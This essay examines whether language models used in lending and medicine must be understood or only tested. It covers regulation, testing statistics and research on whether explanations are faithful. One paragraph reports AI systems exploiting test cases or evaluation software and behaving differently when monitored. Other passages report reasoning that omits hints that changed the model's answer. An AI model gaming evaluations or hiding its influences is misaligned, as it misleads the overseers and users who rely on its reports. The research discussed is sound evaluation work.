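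The FDA was still asking questions about generative devices in August 2026. One difficulty is that device regulation starts from a stated use, but a chatbot approved to summarise symptoms can also answer a question about drug doses. Its maker would have to show that it stays within the approved use or performs safely outside it.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act will turn many of these demands into legal duties. Under the Digital Omnibus, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the high-risk list, including those used for credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it, from a deployer, which uses it. A bank that turns a general-purpose language model into a credit system would probably be both.

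Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must cover its intended purpose, level of accuracy, known risks and human oversight measures. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 does not require a complete account of the model's internal calculations.

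Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These requirements are demanding, but the Article doesn't specify how many errors an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may also help little, since flawed advice misled even the trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial.

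The Act's rules on technical documentation go somewhat further into the system itself, requiring providers to describe a high-risk system's general logic, algorithms and main design choices. The supplier of a general-purpose model must tell companies that build on it about the model's capabilities and limits, though it can protect trade secrets. Under Article 74(13), an authority can demand a high-risk system's source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has exhausted tests, audits and document checks or found them insufficient. Even with the code, the authority would learn little about why a language model refuses an applicant, because the model's weights hold most of what it learned in training.

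Harmonised standards should make these duties more specific. If a provider follows a standard that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards. In October 2025 they released a draft standard on quality management for public comment and adopted measures to speed up the rest, aiming to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. The Commission cited the delay when it proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Without a listed standard, a bank has to argue from the text of Article 14 that three minutes per file, or ten, is enough for effective oversight.

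### Where the demands conflict

Professional users, affected persons and regulators need different evidence about the same recommendation.

| | Professional users | Affected persons | Regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The recommendation in front of them | The decision about them | The institution's use of the system |
| Timing | Before they decide, often within minutes | After the decision, in time to contest it | Before and during use, and after a change or failure |
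| Form | Brief reasons with links to documents | A short letter with the facts, the main reasons and a way to reply | Written limits, test results, logs and named responsibilities |
| Proof | People accept fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones | The stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision | Controls work in practice, and outputs trace to a sufficient rationale |

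A bank can usually give an applicant short reasons and still keep a complete record, because it can draw the applicant's letter from the record. The two conflict when the record supports several explanations, as when repeated runs on one file give different reasons. The bank would then have to find out which reason affected the recommendation before it could summarize the record honestly.

Keeping complete records also conflicts with privacy. Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, and the AI Act will require deployers to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months. Bank statements can reveal an applicant's illness, religion or union membership, and copying every document into a log gives this information another place to leak from. Morrison Foerster lists data minimisation and deletion among the OCC's privacy considerations.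 The bank could preserve the evidence without extra copies by keeping the documents only in the loan file and having the log refer to them.

Trade secrets put the bank in a weak position because it can get only what its contract with the supplier allows. A regulator can use its legal powers, and a European applicant can ask a court to weigh a company's secrecy against the right to an explanation. Greenberg Traurig reports the OCC's view that outsourcing doesn't generally shift a bank's accountability. It also warns that when a product is built on another company's model, the bank may have no contract with that company. The bank therefore needs to secure test access, notice of changes and adequate records before it signs.

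The quickest repair may invalidate the test evidence that regulators want. An officer who discovers that the model counts debts that have ended will want the bank to change the instructions that day, before the model misreads more files. But last month's tests wouldn't cover the new instructions, which might make the model ignore debts that are still running. While it tests the change, the bank could have officers decide files with recent debts without the model. Those applicants would wait longer, and the officers would also make some mistakes.

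## Whether the model must be understood, or only tested

A bank seems to need some understanding of its model to tell a refused applicant truthfully why the model recommended refusal. It may not need that understanding to rely on the recommendations, just as a doctor can prescribe a painkiller without knowing how it works. Researchers worked out the main positions on whether models must be understood between about 2018 and 2022, mostly for models that predicted a single outcome, such as whether a released prisoner would be arrested again. Some want institutions to use only models that people can read. Others would accept an opaque model if it passed strict enough tests, and a third group wants to combine tests with explanations.

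### Models simple enough to read

A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues roughly as follows:

1. An explanation added to a black box afterwards must sometimes be wrong. If it always matched the black box, people could use the explanation instead.
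2. People can't tell which explanations are wrong, so they can't rely on any of them in a high-stakes decision.
3. For most such decisions, someone can build a readable model that is just as accurate.

Rudin concludes that nobody should deploy a black box where an equally accurate readable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a strict version of this proposal, in which the institution must prove that no such model exists, and predicts that black boxes would then rarely qualify.

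Rudin argues that explanations must sometimes be wrong, but uses "explanation" to mean only a second model that imitates the first. If the bank edits a file and reruns the model, it is reporting the model's own output, so the argument doesn't apply. Rudin finds such counterfactuals insufficient for other reasons, partly because the smallest useful change differs from person to person.

Her best-known evidence for the claim about accuracy comes from a comparison with COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 inputs. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules based on age, sex and past offences, and its error rates on records from Broward County, Florida, were similar to those of COMPAS. A long questionnaire also gives staff more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 answers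 will contain at least one error.

Mayo (2022) points out in *The AI/ML Wars* that many of Rudin's cautionary examples seem to have been opaque because companies kept them secret, not because they were complex. COMPAS is one of these, as Rudin acknowledges, so it is weak evidence about neural networks. A bigger problem for the bank is that a loan file also contains a letter, while Rudin's claim about accuracy applies mainly to structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age and income.

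Even on tabular data, the readable model sometimes performs worse. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) compared models that predicted when intensive-care patients were ready to come off a ventilator. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a convolutional neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, the best readable model, scored 0.827. A plainer neural network (0.784) and a random forest (0.748) both did worse than logistic regression, so complexity alone didn't help. Rudin might reply that one round on a fixed dataset is an unfair comparison. When she worked on failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models, finding faults in the data and trying again.

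Rudin still holds her position. In a keynote reported by INFORMS (2026), she argued that when many models predict equally well, people can choose a simple one. But in an interview with Gulan (2026), she called natural language processing the "toughest frontier", where researchers still lack basic definitions. Her lab's plans also extend well beyond high-stakes decisions such as lending, and include interpretable AI-generated music, according to AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026).

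The best reply on her behalf is probably that the bank can keep the language model out of the decision itself. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026) have a language model write decision rules once, as readable code, which then treats identical data identically. The bank could also use its model only to copy income and debts into a form, and make the decision with a scorecard. If the model copied a debt that had ended, the scorecard would still count it, but the officer would have a single figure to check. The letter would affect the decision only if the form had a box for its contents.

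To measure how much accuracy this sacrifices, the bank can run both systems on the same past applications. This is close to a weaker proposal by Rudin, which would require companies that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are. The choice would be easier if someone could build a capable language model that is readable from the start, as work such as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) aims to do.

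### Results instead of reasons

Scientists still disagree about how acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain, but doctors prescribe it because randomised trials showed that it was safe and effective. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that medical AI should earn acceptance the same way, through validation in as many different populations as possible, and cautions against requiring AI to be explainable. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar case in 2019. As *“Just” accuracy?* summarises it, doctors often can't explain why a treatment works and patients are no worse off for that, so accuracy backed by evidence matters most.

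The argument for testing alone assumes that people mainly need good results from a model, that tests measure those results directly, and that current explanations of individual decisions are too unreliable to add much. If these assumptions hold, insisting on explanations can harm patients, because a hospital might choose a model that is easier to understand but misses more disease.

A well-known example seems to count against relying on testing alone. Rich Caruana and colleagues described how a model of pneumonia deaths could rate patients with asthma as safer than other patients, because hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, which kept many of them alive. A hospital that used the score to decide who could go home might have discharged the people who most needed treatment. A test on past records would have missed this, because patients with asthma really did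 die less often in those records.

A defender of testing can fairly answer that the model correctly predicted deaths under the usual care, and that the hospital should have tested it on the decision it meant to make. But someone has to notice that these are different tasks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined language models building prediction models for high-stakes decisions, and found that they didn't reliably allow for the effect of past decisions on outcomes. For frontier models, a fairly simple description of that effect in the prompt appeared to correct this. A lender could make the same mistake if it used to demand a guarantor from anyone with missed payments. Those borrowers may have repaid because of the guarantor, and a model trained on the records could treat missed payments as harmless.

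The comparison with drugs is the weakest part of the argument that testing is enough. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes the rebuttal that people often expect a drug's measured effect to carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) adds that hospitals already require specialist knowledge for some tools, such as X-ray machines, because operators have to control the ways these machines can fail. It also argues that hospitals don't have to choose between testing and explaining, since they can do both.

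Those who side with London can reasonably reply that testing can reveal a drop in accuracy at another hospital, and Ghassemi and her co-authors asked for testing on varied populations for that reason. But testing could at most justify relying on the model's recommendations, and some people are also owed reasons. A patient whose headache goes away has received what the drug was for, while an applicant refused credit still needs to know what to dispute, however low the bank's error rate, and Regulation B requires the reasons to be accurate.

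### How much a clean test shows

Suppose the bank tests n applications and finds no serious error, such as a refusal based on a debt that doesn't exist. Let p be the true rate of serious errors. If the cases are independent, each one has a probability of 1 − p of going well, so the chance of a completely clean test is

(1 − p)^n

The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. With any higher error rate, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

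n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.00

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the bank therefore needs about 30,000 cases with no serious error (29,956 without the approximation). For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it needs about 3,000. The same formula gives the 3% bound for Google's chatbot AMIE, which had no safety stops in 98 conversations.

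A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the bank would then need about 47,000 cases to support the 1-in-10,000 claim. Good models can easily fail a test that requires 30,000 cases without a serious error. A model that makes a serious error in 1 case in 30,000, a third of the permitted rate, has only a 37% chance of passing.

Someone also has to recognise the errors. At 20 minutes a file, checking 30,000 files takes 10,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work. If the reviewers overlook half of all serious errors, finding none in n files supports an upper bound of 6/n rather than 3/n, because they would detect errors at only half the true rate.

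### What breaks the bound

The calculation assumes that the tested cases are a fair sample of the cases the model will be used on, and that the model, its instructions and its behaviour stay the same.

Suppose 60 of the 30,000 applicants in the test are paid in a foreign currency, and the model makes a serious error on 2% of their applications and on no others. The overall error rate is 0.4 in 10,000, well within the limit, and there is a 30% chance that the test finds no errors. If the bank then opens branches near a border and people paid in foreign currency become 10% of its applicants, the same model's error rate rises to 20 in 10,000.

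Rudin describes a similar case from medicine, in which a neural network picked up the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identified the type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a clue can improve accuracy where the same machines are used for the same sort of patient, but mislead the model elsewhere.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, lists sensitivity to the wording of prompts among the things that limit what a test score supports. Paraphrasing each of the bank's 1,000 files 30 ways would help it find out whether wording matters. But if errors depend mostly on the facts in a file, the 30,000 versions still provide only 1,000 independent cases, and the bound is 3 in 1,000. Applicants may also change their wording. If they start having chatbots write their letters, the model will receive a style that was rare in the test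 files.

Even a good test goes out of date when the model is updated. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend "version-locked" evaluation, which ties results to one fixed version of a model. A bank with 10,000 applications a year needs three years to collect 30,000 new ones, and the supplier may replace the model several times in that time. The bank can save most of the labour by running each new version on its old files and having people check only the recommendations and reasons that changed.

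The bank shouldn't also use the test files to refine the model's instructions. Suppose every version of the instructions leads to a serious error in 1 case in 10,000, so each has a 5% chance of showing no serious errors in the test. If the bank tries 20 versions and their errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. The bank can avoid this by running a final test on files nobody has used before. The supplier can also spoil a test by training the model on the test files, even by accident.

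More test cases don't help if a model behaves differently during tests. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, in which some systems exploited visible test cases or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. They also cite experiments that compare a model's behaviour in monitored and unmonitored conditions. In their view, these examples come from particular set-ups and don't show how common the problem is. The problem may matter less for loan recommendations than for scored programming tasks, but a loan application from three years ago used in a test may still look different from a live one.

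The bank's best protection is to audit a random sample of live files, chosen after the model has made its recommendations so that nothing in a file can mark it as a test. The sample also reflects the current applicants and model version, though the review may come too late to help some of those applicants.

### Explanations as part of the evidence

Jia and colleagues take a middle position. They argue that a safe model has to be accurate and rely on factors that make medical sense, and that it shouldn't change its prediction because of a trivial change in its input. Accuracy scores give evidence about the first requirement, and explanation methods give some evidence about the other two. But explanations only approximate the model, and researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate them, so Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations alone can't establish safety.

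Their ventilator model shows how this might work. The team had to decide whether to include in its training data patients who had come off the ventilator and needed it again within 48 hours. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with and without them. The team then picked a patient on whom the two versions disagreed. The version trained with the failed cases included wrongly predicted that this patient was ready to come off the ventilator. The team used influence functions, which estimate how the error on one prediction would change if a given training case had counted slightly more. Three of the 15 training cases most harmful to this prediction were patients who had needed the ventilator again, and the team left that group out of the training data.

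Overall accuracy would barely have distinguished the two versions, so the method gave the team something to investigate that the main test didn't. The evidence is still weak, since it concerns one patient whom the team chose because of the disagreement.

The ranking of the model's inputs is less convincing. It put the patient's level of sedation first and gave almost no weight to age, gender or ethnicity, much as clinicians expected. But an inaccurate ranking that looked sensible would have passed the same check. Mayo asks for severe tests, which a claim would probably fail if it were false, and quotes David Watson's complaint that explanation methods don't estimate their own error rates. Rudin adds that explaining a black box leaves people with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

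Defenders of explanations reply that imperfect ones can still be useful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI, and Cinà and colleagues suggest that developers can use explanations to drop implausible models before an expensive trial. These arguments are strongest when people use explanations to decide what to investigate. A wrong explanation then wastes some time or, at worst, leads them to drop a good model. But if people approve a model because its explanation looks sensible, they may put a dangerous one into use. The bank should therefore be more willing to use explanations to question its model than to resolve doubts about it.

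The bank can't copy much of the ventilator study. Influence functions require the training data, which the supplier holds, and a ranking of thousands of tokens is far harder to judge than a ranking of 25 named inputs.

### What understanding could add

Understanding a model is most valuable for cases that nobody has tested. For example, if a scorecard has no entry for grammar, anyone who reads it can tell without testing that grammar earns no points for any applicant.

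A limited amount of such knowledge about the bank's model could greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the bank knew that serious errors occur only in files with a recently closed debt, which make up 5% of all files. To keep the overall rate below 1 in 10,000, it would have to show a rate below 1 in 500 in those files, which takes about 1,500 clean cases instead of 30,000. This reduction depends on there being no serious errors in the other files. If the model also made a serious error in 1 in 2,000 of those, the overall rate would be nearly 5 in 10,000 even if the recently closed debt files had no errors, and the 1,500 tests would miss the problem because they cover only files with a recently closed debt.

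A person can read a scorecard and confirm that it uses only the factors it lists. Confirming that a language model uses only certain factors would require interpretability methods, and researchers would also need to test whether those methods describe the model faithfully. Such methods might also detect a model that works differently during tests, if its activations differed in some recognisable way. Ulurmak and Kurban want researchers to validate such internal indicators before anyone treats them as measures of safety.

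An experiment could show whether understanding adds anything to testing. Engineers would plant known faults in some copies of a lending model, such as a tendency to count closed debts when the bank statement is in a foreign language, and leave other copies unaltered. One team would get only test files and the ability to run the copies. A second team would get the same resources and the same number of hours, plus interpretability tools. If the team with tools found 30 of 40 planted faults and the testing team found 20, the difference would be 25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 45. The comparison would also have to include false alarms on the unaltered copies, since a team could find every fault by flagging every copy as faulty.

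Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. In a harder version, both teams would predict which applications from a new branch the model will get wrong, before anyone runs it on them. If the testing team predicted just as well, the bank would do better to spend its money on more test files.

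## Whether an explanation reports what produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model actually did, and plausible if its reader finds it convincing. Only a faithful explanation can help the bank find faults in its model or tell an applicant why it refused a loan. Suppose the model favoured refusal because of clumsy grammar in the applicant's letter. An explanation that cited the €410 the applicant pays another lender each month would be plausible but unfaithful. One that cited the letter's four grammatical mistakes would be faithful, but a loan officer would probably take it for a malfunction.

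The bank can't establish what led to a recommendation by asking the model for its reasons. The model samples those reasons as new text, just as it sampled the recommendation, rather than extracting them from a log of the calculation. Its attention can still draw on activations from earlier in the text, so the reasons may reflect what happened, but they don't have to. In training text, loan refusals usually come with financial reasons, so a model is likely to write a financial reason whatever led to its recommendation. To check that reason, the bank has to compare it with other evidence, such as the model's behaviour on altered files.

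### A test with postcodes

In a hypothetical test, the bank prepares 200 pairs of applications that are identical except for the postcode, with one from a wealthy district and the other from a poor district. The model's recommendation differs within 30 pairs, and its written reasons mention the postcode in 3 of those 30.

The recommendation changed in 15% of pairs (95% confidence interval 11% to 21%), but some of the changes may be due to random sampling. If the model refuses a file 90% of the time, two runs on it will disagree 18% of the time. The bank should therefore also run 200 pairs of identical files. If the recommendation differs in only 6 of those (3%), the gap between the two rates is 12 percentage points, with an interval from about 6.5 to 17.5, which is too large to attribute to chance.

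The direction of the changes is also informative, because random changes should favour each postcode about equally often. Suppose that in 24 of the 30 pairs the model refused only the applicant from the poor district, and in 6 it refused only the other one. By McNemar's test, which compares these two counts, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven only about once in 700 tests. The poorer postcode reduced approvals by a net 18 in 200 pairs, or 9 percentage points.

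In the other 27 changed pairs, the reasons left out the postcode, so they are incomplete. They may still be partly true, since a debt could have brought an applicant close enough to refusal for the postcode to make the difference. The 170 unchanged pairs don't show that the postcode had no effect, because it could have raised the chance of refusal from 95% to 99% without changing the observed decision.

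In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of test. A language model read a few applications, proposed factors that might matter and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one factor. The researchers then ran the pairs through seven models, using 2,500 synthetic loan applications. They flagged a factor if it shifted approvals significantly and the models cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed.

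The flagged factors changed loan approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Gemma 3 27B approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often than informal ones. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 points more often when their file listed a minority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the changed decisions. For one pair of applicants with identical finances, its explanations described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem for one and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other.

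To check the method, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour or penalise certain factors without mentioning them. The method caught 34 of 40 such hidden biases, but it can only catch factors that someone proposes. A quality check removed 42% of the candidates, which shows how difficult it is to isolate one factor. A mention in the reasons also doesn't prove that the factor was harmless. Grok 4.1 Fast's reasons often mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The method counted this as a mention even if the background had influenced the decision.

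### Hints that change the answer

Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. Because the answer can depend on this text but not on reasons written afterwards, a chain of thought is a better candidate for a faithful explanation. It may still omit something that affected the answer.

Researchers often use hints to test whether a model's explanation reports what produced its answer. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

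Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. Some hints cited a Stanford professor, while others cited a stolen answer key or an answer the model had supposedly given before. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

These rates don't establish that models have become more faithful since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly double its earlier result, but Young attributes the increase to more explicit hints, a looser standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The rates also depend heavily on the judge. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the main judge, but a second procedure, based on keywords and a panel of other models, gave 82.6% overall. For the professor hints, the main judge gave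 53.9% and the second procedure gave 97.3%.

How often the reasoning acknowledged a hint also depended on the type of hint. By the main judge's count, the rate was 79.4% for stolen answer keys but only 35.5% for answers the model had supposedly given earlier. A note in the applicant's file that the model had recommended refusal last month would resemble the second type.

A cruder keyword count found mentions of the hints in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may also leave out hints because they are summaries. Either way, a bank that keeps only the reasons shown to its loan officer would lose much of the evidence about what influenced the recommendation. It should also keep the chain of thought, if the supplier releases it.

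*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. When a hint named a wrong option as correct, ChatGPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 4.1 Opus 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Following an explicit hint can be reasonable, since users often know things that a model doesn't. But if a model adopted a wrong guess from a referral note and explained it entirely by the patient's symptoms, a triage nurse could think the model had reached the same conclusion independently.

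### Removing the facts that a model cites

Hint experiments test for influences that an explanation leaves out. Researchers can also test whether the facts it cites made any difference. Afolabi and colleagues redacted, one at a time, parts of each question that corresponded to steps in a model's explanation. Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. Only 23.3% of the listed concepts changed the answer when deleted from the question.

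These low percentages overstate the problem if several facts support the same answer, and exam questions often contain several clues to one diagnosis. Suppose an applicant has a €410 debt and three missed payments, and either would be enough for refusal. The model will still recommend refusal if the bank deletes only the debt or only the missed payments. The test would count both as unused, although together they decided the case. The bank should therefore also delete facts in combination.

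Chance can distort the results in the other direction. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions changed the answer more often when the original answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%). They suggest that models reach some right answers by shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. However, a model that gives two answers similar probability is more likely to be wrong, and its answer may also change after a trivial edit or none at all. Rerunning the unedited questions would show how much of the difference is due to this instability.

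Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoid counting only complete changes of answer. They collect 50 responses to each version of a question and measure how far the probabilities of the answers move after an edit. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(y) × ln(P(y)/Q(y))

Here Q(y) is the probability of answer y before the edit, P(y) is its probability after, and the sum runs over all answers. If deleting the €410 debt lowers the chance of refusal from 90% to 10%, D is about 1.76, compared with about 0.01 if correcting the grammar lowers it from 90% to 85%. Matton and colleagues also count how often the explanations cite each concept as an influence. They define faithfulness as the correlation between concepts' effects and their citation rates, so a model scores well if it often cites the debt and rarely cites the grammar.

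On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The uncertainty was about 0.3 in each direction, too much to rank the models, and all three are now old. One question described a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07, so a doctor reviewing the explanation would have checked the fact that mattered less to the answer.

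### Tasks that require written reasoning

Some researchers reply that a chain of thought is informative when a model can't do the task without it. According to Arcuschin and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that carries out part of the computation. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do before it produces the next token. In a longer calculation, it may have to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication. A monitor could then see those results.

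Young reports that Baker and colleagues argue that a chain of thought can help people monitor a model even if it doesn't perfectly mirror the internal computation. By contrast, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) places the reasoning in the model's internal states instead of its text.

Bolla and colleagues' results are loosely consistent with the reply. For MiniMax-M2.5, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 3.5% of the time on easy questions and 38.2% of the time on hard ones. But there were only 23 hard questions, models' answers may be less stable on hard questions, and the test removed facts from the question rather than steps from the reasoning.

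In lending, the reply applies best to calculations. A model probably needs to write down sums to work out a monthly income from six months of irregular wages, refunds and transfers, and an officer can check those sums. But it may not need written steps to judge whether a letter adequately explains a gap in employment. Triage often depends on recognising a pattern, and a model could probably rate chest pain with sweating as urgent without writing first, so its reasoning text may have little to do with the rating.

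Even a necessary chain of thought can be incomplete, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out. In their religion example, both texts used the correct debt-to-income ratio. An officer who checked the arithmetic would have found no error, because the unexplained difference was in the weight given to the ratio.

The bank can test whether a recommendation depends on a written step, if its supplier lets it edit the chain of thought. It could change "€410" to "€140" in the model's working and let it continue. Total repayments, including the new loan, would then fall from 34% of income to 21%, below the bank's 30% limit. If the model still recommended refusal, that line probably didn't determine the recommendation. Lanham and colleagues ran similar tests on Claude models by cutting reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Young reports that the effect on answers varied substantially from task to task.

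### Dividing the recommendation among its inputs

Attribution methods don't rely on the model's account of itself. They give each input a share of some number that describes the output. For a scorecard, the number is the score. For a text, someone has to choose it, and a sensible choice for the bank is the log-odds of "refuse":

L = ln(p(refuse)/p(approve))

L is zero when the two recommendations are equally likely and positive when refusal is more likely. At a temperature of 1, it equals the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. If the supplier doesn't disclose token probabilities, the bank can estimate L by running the file many times. For example, 36 refusals in 40 runs give ln(36/4), or about 2.2. Repeated runs are also better when the model writes a chain of thought, because the final token's probabilities apply only to the chain of thought written in that run.

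The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is a way to divide such a number. It adds the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the result. Because the change can depend on what is already there, it averages over every possible order. With n inputs, the share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is its size, v(S) is the chosen number when the model receives only that set, and the sum runs over all such sets. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Suppose the bank tests the €410 debt and the gap in employment and gets these made-up results:

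| What the file contains | Log-odds of "refuse" |
|---|---|
| Neither | −2 |
| Debt only | 1 |
| Gap only | 0 |
| Both | 2 |

The debt adds 3 if it comes first and 2 if it comes after the gap, so its share is the average, 2.5. The gap adds 2 if it comes first and 1 if it comes after the debt, so its share is 1.5. The shares add up to 4, which is the difference between a file with neither and a file with both.

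This precision is partly misleading, because the shares depend on what "without the debt" means. The bank might get different shares if it deleted the payments than if it replaced them with a typical applicant's debts. The shares also describe how the output changes when the input is edited, not the steps the model takes between input and output.

The method also requires a lot of computation, because 20 inputs have more than a million combinations to test. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) sampled only four random orders and still needed about 440 model calls for each loan application. If the bank also needed 40 runs to estimate each log-odds, each application would take 17,600 calls. An applicant's documents contain thousands of tokens, so the bank would first have to group the tokens into a manageable number of facts.

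Other methods also change the input and watch the output, but attribute a different number. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, describes gSMILE, which works as follows:

1. Create many variants of a prompt by altering its words.
2. Run the model on each variant and measure how far the output has moved from the original. The measure is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into another.
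3. Give variants closer to the original prompt more weight.
4. Fit a simple linear model that predicts the movement from the words in each variant, and show its coefficients as a heat map over the prompt.

A bank could use this method on a rented model, but the distance it measures doesn't show whether a highlighted fact favoured approval or refusal. The heat map could also highlight a word that changed only the tone of the reasons and not the recommendation. For a refusal letter, the log-odds of "refuse" is more relevant.

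### Self-explanations and attributions in credit

AlMarri and colleagues compared models' explanations of their own predictions with Shapley values on three financial tasks, which were predicting bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of professional licences. Four small open models received each case as a list of features and gave a probability. The researchers used Shapley values to estimate how much each feature contributed to that probability, and asked each model whether a feature such as income had a positive, negative or neutral effect. When the models gave a short rationale, their answers matched the direction of the Shapley values for 29% to 57% of features on average, depending on the model, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

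The comparison is a weak test of the reasons in a refusal letter. The models received only the name of a feature, so they described a general tendency rather than one applicant's result. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" effect meant that a feature made bankruptcy more likely, but some models may have taken it to mean good for the company. The loan task had only 12 numerical features, and the best result was 8 matches, so the 95% confidence interval for the match rate ran from about 35% to 90%.

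AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer example of a plausible explanation that may be unfaithful. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, they tested three open models on records from the American lender LendingClub. All three produced statements that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely, as any loan officer would expect. But for Gemma-2-9B, the Shapley values suggested that very high ratios raised the estimated chance of repayment. A letter that attributed this model's refusal to a very high ratio would have sounded plausible, even though, by this measure, the ratio had counted in the applicant's favour.

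The models' accounts often agreed with the Shapley values, for instance on LendingClub's risk grades. But an account based on general knowledge of lending will be right whenever the model behaves as lenders expect, so agreement in ordinary cases is weak evidence of faithfulness. A bank would learn more from cases where its model departs from normal lending practice, as with the effect of grammar.

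A counterfactual can be useful even when the model's reasons are unfaithful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests medical models, distinguishes whether the cited facts support an answer from whether the model can identify a realistic change that would justify a different one. The bank can remove the €410 debt, rerun the model and report the result, whatever reasons the model gave.

### Tracing the computation inside the model

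Attribution graphs are meant to show what happened inside a model between the input and the output. Researchers first train a replacement for the part of each layer that transforms each token's vector separately. The replacement, often a cross-layer transcoder, imitates the original but uses a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature stands for something a person can name, such as "regular payment to a lender". For one prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature affects later features and the output. They remove the weakest links, label what remains and draw a graph from the applicant's words to the output "refuse". To check an important link, they can suppress a feature in the original model and see whether the output changes as predicted.

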